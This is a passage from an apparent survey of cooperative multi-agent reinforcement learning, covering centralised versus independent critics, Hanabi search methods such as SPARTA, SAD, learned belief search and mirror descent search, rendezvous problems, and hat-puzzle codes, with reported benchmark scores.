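The advantage $\mathcal{A}$ measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. The update makes the agent's action more likely next time if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The ratio $\rho_m$ measures how much the policy has changed since the agents collected the data, and clipping removes the incentive to change it by more than a small fraction $c$ in one update.

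MAPPO doesn't require the team's value to split into parts. But even a critic with the correct value for every joint action would not fix the coordination failure in the climbing game. Whether $a_0$ becomes more likely depends on its average result against B's current behaviour, and at the start that average is −6.3 whether or not the critic takes B's action as input. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that centralised and decentralised critics produce the same expected gradient if they use histories, so a centralised critic cannot fix the coordination failures of independent learners. In Sokota and colleagues' test on Tiny Hanabi, the actor-critic method that solved only one of six games had a centralised critic.

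Many systems also use one network for all the agents. Every agent's experience then trains the same weights, which makes better use of the data. However, *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that separate networks specialise better in each agent's role. Two agents with the same network and the same history must have the same action probabilities. If they need to do different things, such as one going through a door while the other waits, the best they can do is each choose at random with equal odds, which succeeds half the time. Designers usually fix this by adding the agent's number to the network's input.

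### Exploring while sending readable signals

In Hanabi, exploration interferes with communication as well. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, but its partner reads those actions as signals. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out the effect for agents that play their best-rated action, called the greedy action, with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise choose at random among all the actions $U$. If $u^*(\tau)$ is the greedy action in situation $\tau$, the partner's belief update has to use the probability:

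$$\pi(u \mid \tau) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}\big[u = u^*(\tau)\big] + \frac{\varepsilon}{|U|}$$

The last term is the same in every situation, so it makes the action less informative about which situation the agent is in. Two-player Hanabi has 20 actions. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and an agent's greedy policy uses a certain hint only in a situation that arises 1% of the time. Without exploration, the hint would make the partner certain of that situation. With exploration, the partner is only about 65% sure, because random choice sometimes produces the same hint in the other 99% of cases. Exploration weakens rare and specific signals most, which gives the partner less reason to learn to respond to them.

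The Bayesian Action Decoder avoided this by exploring over whole prescriptions, but that required tracking a public belief. Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) keeps ordinary exploration but has each agent choose two actions per turn during training, one exploratory and one greedy. The game carries out the exploratory action, while the agent's teammates also receive the greedy action as an extra input so they can learn to interpret it. After training, the agents stop exploring and play the greedy action, which teammates can observe in the game, so the extra input is no longer needed.

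In a small game much like Tiny Hanabi's game E, independent Q-learning averaged about 9.5 out of a possible 10. Adding the greedy action as an input raised this to 9.97. For Hanabi itself, Hu and Foerster trained each method 13 times and reported these average scores out of 25:

| Players | Independent Q-learning | VDN | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 | 23.83 | 23.87 |
| 3 | 23.02 | 23.71 | 23.69 |
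| 4 | 21.99 | 23.03 | 23.27 |
| 5 | 20.60 | 21.18 | 22.06 |

SAD scored higher than any previous learning method, but with two players it beat independent Q-learning by only a tenth of a point. The "independent" agents also shared one network, so they already had part of the benefit of centralised training. SAD makes signals easier to read but does not search for better codes.

### Centralised and independent training since 2025

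*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that, for years, papers introducing a centralised critic did not compare it with a decentralised version of the same method. In that study's own comparison, decentralised critics often did better. Much of the older evidence also came from StarCraft and simulated football, where a team plays against scripted opponents. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) found that methods that led on those games can fall behind standard ones on purely cooperative tasks. They tested only centrally trained methods, so their result is a reason for caution about the old benchmarks but provides little evidence about independent learning.

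*TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison, using a battle simulator whose agents see only a fan-shaped area in front of them. MAPPO differs from independent PPO mainly in that its critic sees the full state. Both did well in most of the eight scenarios, and independent PPO won more often than MAPPO in three. In two of those three, the agents' own observations were enough to judge how the battle was going. In two other scenarios, where enemies start out of sight, MAPPO's centralised critic made much more accurate estimates. Among methods that learn action values, QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several scenarios.

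Extra information in training seems to help less when agents have to invent a code. In one experiment in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), one agent sees a hidden value and has to signal it to others. Agents trained with independent PPO scored 0.562 and those trained with MAPPO scored 0.531, a difference well within the noise. A hand-designed signalling scheme scored about 0.4 higher than either.

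*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of predators chasing prey on a grid. Predators that learned values for joint actions did worse than independent learners and did not coordinate more. Like Claus and Boutilier's agents, they chose actions by averaging over the partner's possible actions. When both predators instead took the best joint action in their table, they caught fast prey 42% sooner on a small grid. They gained nothing on a larger grid, where they had usually never tried that action. The task is a weak test of teamwork because one predator could catch prey alone.

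Other results are mixed. A centralised critic with shared parameters produced the best policy on Bhustali and colleagues' hardest maintenance problem, with a loss of 6.3% compared with an average of 10.3%. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compared centralised, centrally trained and independent methods on task allocation, and none was best on every measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls independent learners surprisingly strong baselines, especially when they share parameters and have similar roles. Centralised training is therefore most likely to help when judging a position requires information that the agents cannot see, but it has no general advantage over well-tuned independent learning.

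Agents can also form an unspoken agreement without a centralised critic, by learning at the same time. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained four independent PPO agents, with separate networks, to predict one another's next actions. Agents that received no observations scored about 9, while agents that had memory and could see their neighbours' previous moves scored 10. All of them had learned to be predictable rather than to predict, and their scores roughly halved when agents with fixed habits replaced two of the four.

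## Searching for better moves from an agreed policy

A policy network has to handle millions of situations with one set of weights, so even a well-trained one chooses poorly in some of them. During a game, a player faces one situation at a time and can spend seconds or minutes on it. Lerer and colleagues' 2019 method, SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents), uses that time to improve on a policy that a Hanabi team has already agreed on. This policy, called the blueprint, is a complete joint policy that is common knowledge among the players. It can be trained or hand-coded, but it must always choose the same action for the same history.

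### One player searches

In single-agent search, the team agrees that one player, say Alice, will search and that her partner Bob will follow the blueprint throughout. Because Bob's policy is fixed and known, Alice can treat him as part of the environment, which makes her problem an ordinary single-agent one with partial observations.

Alice keeps a list of all the hands she might hold, with a probability for each. The probabilities start from the card counts, and she updates them as the game goes on:

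1. When new cards come into view, she adjusts the probabilities for the copies that remain.
2. When Bob gives her a hint, she removes every hand that contradicts it.
3. When Bob takes any action, she works out what the blueprint would have had him do for each hand on her list. She removes the hands for which it would have chosen something else.

The third update works because Bob can see Alice's hand, so his choice depends on it. This update corresponds to the partner-policy factor in Bayes' theorem, which is always 0 or 1 when the blueprint is deterministic.

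On her turn, Alice compares the legal actions by simulation. She draws a hand from her list at random, takes the action in a simulated copy of the game, and lets both players follow the blueprint to the end. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the action's value:

$$Q(\tau^A, a) = \sum_{\tau} B^A(\tau)\; \mathbb{E}\big[R \,\big|\, \tau, a, \pi_b\big]$$

Here $\tau^A$ is Alice's own history, $\tau$ is a possible course of the whole game including the hidden cards, $B^A(\tau)$ is the probability she gives it, $R$ is the reward still to come, and $\pi_b$ is the blueprint. She plays the action with the highest estimate if that estimate is more than 0.05 points above the estimate for the blueprint's action. Otherwise she plays the blueprint's action. After simulating each action at least 100 times, she stops simulating those whose estimates are clearly below the best. The threshold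 and the early stopping together cut the number of simulations about tenfold.

The search looks only one action ahead. In the simulations, Alice goes back to the blueprint after that action, although in the real game she will search again on her next turn. Lerer and colleagues found that the expected score at the start of a game matched the blueprint's average, then rose steadily as she made more improvements.

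### Both players search

Bob cannot start searching under this agreement, because Alice would still be ruling out hands based on a blueprint he no longer followed, and she might rule out the hand she actually holds. Scores fall when two players search independently in this way.

In multi-agent search, the players also agree in advance on the search procedure, so that each can reconstruct what the other's search would have found. Suppose Alice searches and then gives Bob a hint, having seen his hand, which he cannot see. For each hand he might hold, Bob works out what Alice would have believed about her own cards and reruns her search. He keeps only the hands for which the search produces the hint he received.

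Alice does the same calculation, even for hands she can see Bob does not hold. Later searches depend on what she would have done if Bob had held them, and both players need the same answer. The result is a prescription, and each player computes a copy of it, as with the coordinator.

For the copies to match, the players need identical versions of:

- the rules of the game and the starting probabilities of the hidden cards;
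- the blueprint for every seat, including how it settles ties;
- the public record of actions, hints and revealed cards;
- the search depth and the policy that the simulations follow after the first action;
- the number of simulations, the rule for dropping weak actions and the threshold for leaving the blueprint;
- the random seed;
- the limit on how many private histories they will work through, and the rule for who may search when.

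The computers probably need to do their arithmetic identically too, since a rounding difference could reverse a near tie.

### Limiting the cost

In two-player Hanabi, the searcher can have nearly 10 million possible private histories, so running the search for each one could take millions of times more computation than running it once. Lerer and colleagues therefore have the players agree on a limit called the max range. In the simplest version, a player with more possible histories than the max range follows the blueprint on that turn. The number of histories depends only on public information, so everyone knows whether the player searched.

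This rule would prevent search on many turns, especially early in the game. Retrospective belief updates let a player search immediately and leave the reconstruction for later. Suppose Alice moves first, when she has nearly 10 million possible histories. She searches anyway and gives Bob a public hint, which might rule out all but 100,000 of those histories. If the budget allows 100,000, the players can then reconstruct her search. Otherwise, they wait for later hints and plays to reduce the number further.

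Bob follows the blueprint until the players have worked through Alice's past searches, because he doesn't yet know what her actions imply about his hand. Alice can keep searching, since she knows exactly how Bob chooses his moves. The players work through her searches from the oldest to the newest. When they rule out a history at one move, they also rule out every later history that continues from it. Once nothing is left to reconstruct, whoever moves next may search. At least one player can therefore always search, and with a max range of zero the method reduces to single-agent search.

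Lerer and colleagues measured the effect of the budget using SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program, as the blueprint:

| Max range | Share of turns with search | Simulations per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 150,000 | 24.21 |
| 80 | 56.2% | 3 million | 24.30 |
| 400 | 65.1% | 13 million | 24.40 |
| 2,000 | 77.2% | 52 million | 24.46 |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 180 million | 24.48 |

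A budget of a few hundred histories is enough to get most of the benefit of a second searcher. Raising the budget from 2,000 to 10,000 histories more than tripled the number of simulations but added only 0.02 points.

### The guarantee

Lerer and colleagues proved that search cannot make the team worse than the blueprint, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows. The result covers both single-agent and multi-agent search:

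$$V_{\text{search}} - V_{\text{blueprint}} \;\ge\; -\frac{2\,T\,\Delta\,|A|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $V$ is the team's expected return, $T$ is the maximum number of moves, $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $N$ is the number of simulations at each decision.

The proof starts with a single decision. The searcher picks the action with the highest estimate, so it can be worse than the blueprint's action only if the simulations overrated it or underrated the blueprint's action. The loss is therefore at most twice the largest error in any estimate. Each estimate is the average of $N/|A|$ independent simulations, and the expected size of the largest error is at most

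$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{N}}\,\sqrt{2\ln(2|A|)}.$$

Since $\ln(2|A|)$ is at most $2|A|$, twice this error is at most $2\Delta|A|/\sqrt{N}$. The proof then replaces the blueprint with search one move at a time, starting from the first. There are at most $T$ replacements, and each lowers the expected return by no more than $2\Delta|A|/\sqrt{N}$.

The bound is far too loose to be useful as a number. In a Hanabi game with 70 moves, 20 actions and 25 points at stake, using 10,000 simulations per decision only rules out a loss of more than 700 points. Ruling out a loss of a tenth of a point would take about 490 billion simulations per decision. The theorem does establish that search does no systematic harm when beliefs are exact, but the size of the benefit has to be measured in experiments.

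### The Hanabi results of 2019

Lerer and colleagues tested SPARTA on several two-player blueprints. Each cell shows the average score out of 25 and the share of perfect games. Multi-agent search used a maximum range of 2,000.

| Blueprint | No search | Single-agent search | Multi-agent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| Deep Q-learning | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
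| Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

The 24.61 was the best two-player result at the time, up from 24.08. Search helped the weakest blueprint most, and most of the improvement came from having just one player search. With SmartBot, single-agent search took about 2 core-hours per game (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), while multi-agent search with a max range of 10,000 took about 90 core-hours.

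No reliable statistics existed for the best human players. Experienced players told the researchers that top pairs might get perfect scores in 60% to 70% of games when they aimed for them. Some shuffles make a perfect score impossible, and nobody knows the highest achievable average.

Single-agent search also raised the SAD scores from 23.99 to 24.61 with three players, from 23.81 to 24.49 with four, and from 23.01 to 23.91 with five. It improved hand-written hat-coding strategies too. Multi-agent search needs much more computation in these games because each player sees more cards, which increases the number of possible private histories.

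The researchers also trained a network to imitate SmartBot with single-agent search, using 1.3 million games. Without searching, the network scored 23.32, so it kept about a quarter of the improvement from search while using very little computation during play. Adding single-agent search to this network raised its score to 24.37. A team could repeat this cycle of search and imitation, but the cycle isn't guaranteed to reach the best joint policy.

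### Learned beliefs and shorter simulations

Much of the cost of single-agent search comes from keeping exact beliefs and playing every simulation to the end. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, used approximations for both. A neural network guesses the searcher's hand one card at a time, from the oldest card $c_1$ to the newest $c_n$:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid \tau^i) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(c_k \mid c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}, \tau^i)$$

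The network bases each guess on the earlier ones, so it can represent connections between cards that the Bayesian Action Decoder loses by using separate probabilities. It learns from games between copies of the blueprint, with the true hands as the answers. During play, the searcher samples hands from the network and discards any that contradict the hints or the visible cards.

Each simulation stops after a set number of moves, and the blueprint's value estimate replaces playing out the rest of the game. Hu and colleagues also redesigned the blueprint network so that only public information enters its memory, while a player's private view of the cards enters separately at each move. The same copy of the memory can then be used for every sampled hand, whereas SPARTA had to replay each sampled game from the beginning to restore the network's memory.

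With simulations of 16 moves, the learned version raised the blueprint's score from 24.08 to 24.48 and took 47 seconds per game. SPARTA's single-agent search scored 24.52 on the same hardware in 215 seconds. The difference in running time grew with the size of the hand. When each player held six cards, SPARTA scored 24.82 in 1,747 seconds per game, and the learned version scored 24.76 in 42 seconds. With seven cards, SPARTA ran out of memory, while the learned version raised the blueprint's score from 23.67 to 24.26. In standard Hanabi, depending on the length of the simulations, the learned version's results ranged from 55% of SPARTA's improvement at 35.8 times the speed to 91% at 4.6 times the speed.

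Playing simulations to the end did slightly worse than stopping after 16 moves. Hu and colleagues suspect that full-length simulations lead the searcher into positions that were rare in training, where the learned beliefs are less reliable. Search is most useful when it finds moves the blueprint undervalued, and those moves tend to lead to such positions. The belief network is also valid only while the partner follows the blueprint. When both players used the method, the score fell from 24.48 to 24.34.

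### Moves that need a new response

A player using SPARTA also cannot discover a move that helps only if the partner responds in a new way, because every simulation continues with the blueprint. Running more simulations does not remove this limitation.

*Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small game. Alice stands on a balcony, and Bob stands below, next to a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. It is the trampoline one time in ten. Alice can see which it is, but Bob sees only whether she jumps. If she jumps and he releases the trampoline, the team scores 1. If she jumps and he doesn't release a trampoline, the fall kills her. If he releases the tiger, it eats him.

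Under a blueprint in which Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls the lever, neither can do better by changing policy alone. But Alice would have no reason to jump if there were a tiger, so if she jumps, Bob should infer that there is no tiger and pull the lever. Only two of 20 MAPPO training runs found this solution, and none of 24 QMIX runs did.

Checking every joint change is impractical in a larger game such as Hanabi, where Alice has about 20 possible actions and Bob has about 20 possible responses to each. There are therefore about $20^{20}$, or $10^{26}$, plans that specify Bob's response to every action.

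#### Training during the game

*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) avoids listing these plans by continuing to train the policy network during play. Before a move, the program copies the blueprint network and trains the copy on simulated games that start from the current situation. Each simulation follows the copy's policy for a fixed number of moves, then uses the blueprint's value estimate instead of playing out the rest of the game. The program then compares the new policy with the blueprint over 10,000 simulated games and uses the new policy only if it is better by a set margin. The network generalises between similar situations, so the program does not need to examine each one separately.

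In the multi-agent version, the starting situations come from the public belief, and the training changes both players' behaviour at once. Each player could in principle repeat the training and get the same network. Fickinger and colleagues kept the engineering simple by training the network once and giving it to both players. Their experiment therefore tests how good the joint policies are, but not whether two separate machines could reproduce them.

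Multi-agent fine-tuning and multi-agent SPARTA both started from a blueprint policy that scored 24.23 in standard Hanabi. Fine-tuning raised the score to 24.62 and SPARTA to 24.61, a difference smaller than the statistical error. In a harder version with two hint tokens instead of eight, fine-tuning scored 23.76 and SPARTA 23.67, with perfect scores in 31.0% and 26.9% of games respectively. Each figure comes from 2,000 games. The gap in perfect games is large enough to suggest that joint changes help, but the gap in average score could be chance.

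#### Self-explaining deviations

The balcony jump is what Hu, Sokota and colleagues call a self-explaining deviation. It looks like a mistake under the blueprint, but a partner who assumes it was deliberate can work out the intended response. In a real example, a woman rang the emergency number and ordered a pizza, and the dispatcher eventually realised that she was in danger and could not speak freely.

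Their search method, IMPROVISED, looks only for pairs consisting of one surprising action $a_1$ by Alice and one response $a_2$ by Bob. It works as follows:

1. From the public belief $b$, both players list the actions that Alice would never take under the blueprint, whatever her private information. Any of these will tell Bob that she has left the blueprint.
2. For each pair, both players calculate how much the team would score on average if Alice used the deviation only when it helped:

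$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1 \sim b}\,\max\big[\,q(b, s_1, a_1, a_2),\; q(b, s_1)\,\big]$$

3. From these averages, both players work out how Bob will respond to each surprising action. If several responses are equally good, Bob has no way to know which one Alice had in mind, so the calculation gives each the same probability.
4. Alice now uses her actual private information. She deviates if the expected return, given Bob's response, is higher than the blueprint's.

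In the formula, $s_1$ is Alice's private information, $q(b, s_1, a_1, a_2)$ is the expected return if Alice plays $a_1$, Bob plays $a_2$, and both then resume the blueprint, and $q(b, s_1)$ is the expected return from following the blueprint throughout. In the balcony game, the average for "jump, then pull" is the probability of a trampoline, 0.1, and the average for every other pair of actions is 0. IMPROVISED found this solution in every run. The method requires that Alice's action be public and that Bob's response not depend on his private information.

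The Hanabi finesse is a deviation of this kind. It pays off fully only if the third player then plays the hinted card, so Hu, Sokota and colleagues needed a blueprint under which that player would do so. Policies trained without human data played the card in only 32% to 43% of suitable situations, compared with 86% for a network trained to imitate people. That network started a finesse itself in only one of 1,183 opportunities.

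The researchers applied search to 200 of these opportunities. The version of IMPROVISED that maximises expected return made 51 finesses, and a version that maximises the chance of any improvement made 62. SPARTA made 15. Some of the missed finesses were not errors, because the search had found a better move. Over 100 full games, IMPROVISED made 29 finesses and SPARTA made 3, though expert human players use them much more often.

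In full games, IMPROVISED also raised the imitation network's average score from 17.8 to 23.54. The paper gives no SPARTA score for the same games, so it is unclear how much of this increase required joint deviations. Each game took 10 to 12 hours on 20 processor cores and two graphics processors, even though the researchers computed the response rule once and shared it between the players.

#### Joint Policy Search

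Tian and colleagues also search for changes by several players. Their formula for valuing such a change has one term for each complete situation $h$, including hidden cards:

$$\rho(h) = P'(h)\Big[\sum_a \sigma'(a \mid h)\,v(h,a) - v(h)\Big]$$

$P'(h)$ is the probability of reaching $h$ under the new policy, $\sigma'$ gives the new action probabilities, and $v$ gives values under the old policy. The term is zero wherever the players' behaviour has not changed. Adding the remaining terms gives the exact change in the team's expected return.

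In the balcony game, suppose a fall scores −10. Alice's decision to jump when there is a trampoline contributes $0.1 \times (-10 - 0) = -1$, because Bob does not pull the lever under the old policy. Bob's decision to pull contributes $0.1 \times (1 - (-10)) = 1.1$. The total is 0.1, even though Alice's change looks harmful on its own.

In small games, the formula made the search 3 to 30 times faster than re-evaluating the game for each candidate. In one test game, a player sends a private number as a string of binary signals. A standard solver scored 0.85 with strings of five to seven signals, and Joint Policy Search raised this to a perfect 1.00.

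For bridge, Tian and colleagues used the search during training rather than during play. In 5% of practice games, the program stopped at a position and tried different bids for a player and the player's partner, with an opponent's bid in between. It then trained on the best sequences. In actual games, both partners had the improved network, so neither needed to reconstruct any search.

The trained agent played ten other agents, each from a separate training run. It won by 0.66 international match points per deal, compared with 0.37 for an agent trained with search over only one player's bids and 0.27 for one that simply trained longer. Searching in 10% of games instead of 5% reduced the margin to 0.39, apparently because the network overfitted.

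The 0.63-point win over WBridge5 has a standard error of 0.22, and the previous best margin of 0.41 came from only 64 deals, so the two results may not differ. The match covered only bidding, and a solver that saw all the cards decided how many tricks each side would take, while WBridge5 bids with ordinary play in mind. The version for large games also relies on samples and isn't guaranteed to avoid making the policy worse.

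### Search by small updates

Multi-agent search from a public belief spends most of its computation on private histories that no player has. In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) found that players can avoid this work if each makes only a small change to the blueprint.

One approach starts from a learning algorithm that updates the joint policy at every possible history at once. During a game, a player needs the updated policy only for the history it is in. It can estimate the value of each action there by simulation and apply the algorithm's update to that decision alone. If every player does this, the team behaves as if the algorithm had updated the whole joint policy, so it gets any improvement the algorithm guarantees.

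Mirror descent search uses this update, where $\eta$ is the step size:

$$\pi'(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a)\,e^{\eta\,Q(a)}$$

Sokota and colleagues proved that any update that changes the joint policy improves it, provided the step is small enough and the old policy gives every action some probability. In the proof, the update moves the players' action probabilities in a direction that raises the team's expected return. Because the return varies smoothly with those probabilities, a small enough step cannot overshoot.

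Suppose the blueprint gives one action a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. With the step size of 20 used for Hanabi, the second action becomes more likely than the first only if its estimated value is at least 0.11 points higher. The more strongly the blueprint favours an action, the larger the difference in estimated value needed for a player to switch to another. This keeps everyone's behaviour close to the blueprint, so beliefs learned from it stay approximately right and players don't have to rerun their teammates' searches.

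Sokota and colleagues compared the methods on standard two-player Hanabi, using blueprints that scored about 24.23:

| Method | Players who search | Time per move | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTA | One | 3 seconds | 24.57 |
| SPARTA | Both | 450 seconds | 24.61 |
| Fine-tuning | One | 35 seconds | 24.59 |
| Fine-tuning | Both | 180 seconds | 24.62 |
| Mirror descent search | Both | 2 seconds | 24.62 |

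The standard errors are 0.02 or 0.03, so mirror descent search matched the best earlier methods in about a hundredth of the time. It also used learned beliefs, while the other methods in the table used exact ones. In a version with seven-card hands and four hint tokens, it scored 24.28, compared with 24.18 for multi-agent fine-tuning, which took 310 seconds per move.

The theorem doesn't fully cover these experiments, because the players chose the most probable action after the update instead of sampling one, and their beliefs and values were estimates. Very small steps missed improvements, and very large ones took the players so far from the blueprint that they could score worse than if they had followed it. Small steps also make some joint changes hard to find. For example, if Bob almost never pulls the lever, an update is likely to make Alice even less willing to jump.

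*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a game-playing system built around the same kind of search. One network learns a policy and a value estimate from self-play, and another learns to predict the hidden information. On each turn, the system samples the hidden information, simulates the candidate actions, and makes one learning update to the current decision. Ataraxos set new Hanabi records with two, three, four and five players. The two-player record took about a hundredth of the computation used for the previous one.

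The same design beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player of the board game Stratego, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ arrangements of the pieces, far too many for methods that rely on a public belief.

A single update limits how much search can improve the blueprint. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) continued training the policy for many updates during play in competitive two-player games, with a penalty for moving away from the blueprint. They proved that the penalty limits how far the final policy can move, and their method won more than 80% of Battleship games against the same blueprint without search. They did not test cooperative games, where more updates would also take each player further from the policy its teammates use to interpret its actions.

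## What advance agreement supplies: roles, codes and shared randomness

Players who use multi-agent search agree in advance on who may search when, how to read each action and which random numbers to use. In a game as complicated as Hanabi, it is hard to tell how much each part of the agreement helps. A few simpler problems separate the parts, and some are small enough to solve with a short calculation.

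### Roles in the telephone problem

Steve Alpern posed the telephone problem in a 1976 talk. Two players are in separate rooms, each with $n$ telephones. Every phone in one room is wired to exactly one phone in the other, but the players don't know which. In each round, each player picks up one phone and says hello, and they want to reach each other as soon as possible. The phones have no labels that both players can see, so the players can't agree to use phone 1.

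The players can agree that one will stay at a single phone while the other tries all $n$ in random order. The right phone is equally likely to be in any position in that order, so the expected number of rounds is $(n+1)/2$. According to *On the effect of symmetry requirement for rendezvous on the complete graph* (2020), Anderson and Weber proved that no pair of strategies does better. If both players instead pick a phone at random in every round, they succeed with probability $1/n$ each time and need $n$ rounds on average.

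Players without roles can still agree on a strategy, as long as both follow the same one. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2026), in *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations*, mention the idea of printing such a strategy in a survival guide for people who have to find each other in an unfamiliar place. The instruction "you wait and your friend searches" would fail, because both readers would wait. The strategy has to use chance to make the players behave differently.

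The Anderson-Weber strategy, from 1990, does this as follows:

1. Each player picks a phone at random. If the call fails, that phone becomes the player's home phone.
2. For the next $n-1$ rounds, each player either stays at the home phone, with probability $\theta$, or tries all the other phones in random order.
3. If they have still not connected, both repeat step 2 with fresh random choices.

With ten phones, the best $\theta$ is about 0.27. In each block of nine rounds, there is a 39% chance that exactly one player stays, and then they are certain to connect. There is a 53% chance that both move around, and then they connect 59% of the time. In the remaining 7% of blocks both stay and cannot connect. Averaging over these cases gives 8.53 rounds:

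| Agreement | Expected rounds with $n$ phones | With 10 phones |
|---|---|---|
| One stays, one searches | $(n+1)/2$ | 5.5 |
| Both use the Anderson-Weber strategy | about $0.829n$ for large $n$ | 8.53 |
| Both choose at random every round | $n$ | 10 |

A shared strategy without roles therefore saves about a round and a half compared with random choice, and roles save three more rounds. Better strategies without roles exist, but the known improvements in average time are tiny. Weber proved in *The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K3* (2009) that the Anderson-Weber strategy is the best possible for three phones. Cembrano and colleagues found a better strategy for every larger number of phones. In their version, when a player moves around in three consecutive blocks and the first two searches started at the same phone, the third starts there too. Otherwise, the third starts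 at a new phone. With four phones, this saves about a thousandth of a round.

Nobody knows the best strategy without roles for four or more phones. *Codes, Lower Bounds, and Phase Transitions in the Symmetric Rendezvous Problem* (2016) proves that any such strategy takes at least $0.638n$ rounds on average for large $n$, so roles would keep their advantage even if someone found the best one. The same paper gives a strategy without roles that almost always connects the players within $4n$ rounds when $n$ is large. The Anderson-Weber strategy always leaves some chance of failure after $4n$ rounds, because both players may keep making the same choice.

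Roles also help two people who are looking for each other on a line. They start two units apart and walk at up to one unit per time step, but neither knows which way the other is, and they have no common sense of left and right. Cembrano and colleagues report that the shortest expected meeting time is 3.25 with assigned roles and between 4.1520 and 4.2574 without them. In the best plan with roles, one person moves less than the other but does not stand still the whole time.

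### Codes and hat puzzles

A code is an agreement about what actions mean. Hat puzzles show how much a good code can achieve. Suppose four players wear hats numbered 0, 1 or 2, and each sees every hat but their own. Player 1 may announce one number, and the others must then each name the number on their own hat.

The players agree that player 1 will add up the other three hats and announce the remainder after division by 3. If players 2, 3 and 4 wear 2, 1 and 2, the sum is 5 and player 1 announces 2. Player 2 sees a 1 and a 2, which add up to 3, and works out that $2 - 3 = -1$, which leaves remainder 2. Players 3 and 4 find their numbers in the same way. In general, with $k$ possible numbers, player 1 announces $g$ and player $i$ recovers $c_i$:

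$$g = \sum_{j \neq 1} c_j \bmod k, \qquad c_i = g - \sum_{j \neq 1,\, i} c_j \bmod k$$

One announcement with three possible values tells three people three different things, because each listener already knows every part of the sum except one.

Christopher Cox, Jessica de Silva and colleagues applied this to five-player Hanabi in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015). In their simpler strategy, each hand gets a number from 0 to 7 for a recommended move. Numbers 0 to 3 mean playing the first, second, third or fourth card, and 4 to 7 mean discarding the corresponding card. A fixed list of priorities determines the recommendation, so everyone who can see a hand gives it the same number.

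The player giving a hint adds the numbers of the other four hands and takes the remainder after division by 8. Each remainder corresponds to one of eight kinds of hint, since the player can name either a rank or a colour to any of four teammates. In the paper's example, the hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2, which add up to 6, and 6 means a colour hint to the third player clockwise, regardless of which colour it names. The player whose number is 4 sees the hands worth 0, 0 and 2, subtracts their total from 6 to get 4, and knows to discard the first card.

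The strategy also specifies when a recommendation is too old to follow. If two players each hold a red 2 when red 2 is playable, one hint can lead both to play it, and the team would lose a life on the second play. In a million simulated games, the team averaged 23.00 points and never lost its third life.

Cox and colleagues also designed a stronger code that describes cards instead of recommending moves. The players use public information to pick the card in each hand that is most likely to be playable, then divide its possible identities into eight groups. A hint tells each player which group their card belongs to, and two hints about the same card always identify it unless it is already useless. Players using this code averaged 24.68. Players who followed the same rules for choosing moves but cheated by looking at their own cards averaged 24.87.

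Bard and colleagues tested a version of the stronger code, a bot called WTFWThat, with two to five players. SmartBot, the hand-written program from the search experiments, uses conventions closer to those of human players:

| Players | WTFWThat (hat code) | SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.45 | 22.99 |
| 3 | 24.20 | 23.12 |
| 4 | 24.83 | 22.19 |
| 5 | 24.89 | 20.25 |

The hat code does better as the team grows because a single hint informs every listener. With two players there is only one listener, so the sum has one term and combining messages gains nothing. The simpler strategy's list of codes would also shrink from eight to two, because each player has only one teammate to give a hint to. Learning methods have since reached similar scores in larger teams. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) reports an average of 24.91, apparently with four players.

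Lerer and colleagues point out that WTFWThat makes no use of grounded information, so its hints are useful only to players who know the code. Even a small disagreement about the code makes it fail. If the player who should discard their first card counts the seats anticlockwise, they read the hint in the example as 5 instead of 6, subtract 2, and get 3, which means "play your fourth card". A player using the code would also read a stranger's ordinary hint as one of eight instructions, half of which are to play a card. Bard and colleagues assumed that hat-coding bots would do badly with unfamiliar partners but did not test this.

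An agreement of this kind can help even when nobody sends a signal. The online demonstration *Guessing game simulator* has five players simultaneously guess the colours of their own hats. The colours are numbered, and each player guesses the number that would make the sum of all five hats divisible by the number of colours. With two colours, all five are right half the time, compared with one time in 32 if they guess independently. Each player still does no better than chance, but the agreement makes them all right or all wrong together.

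### Shared randomness against an opponent

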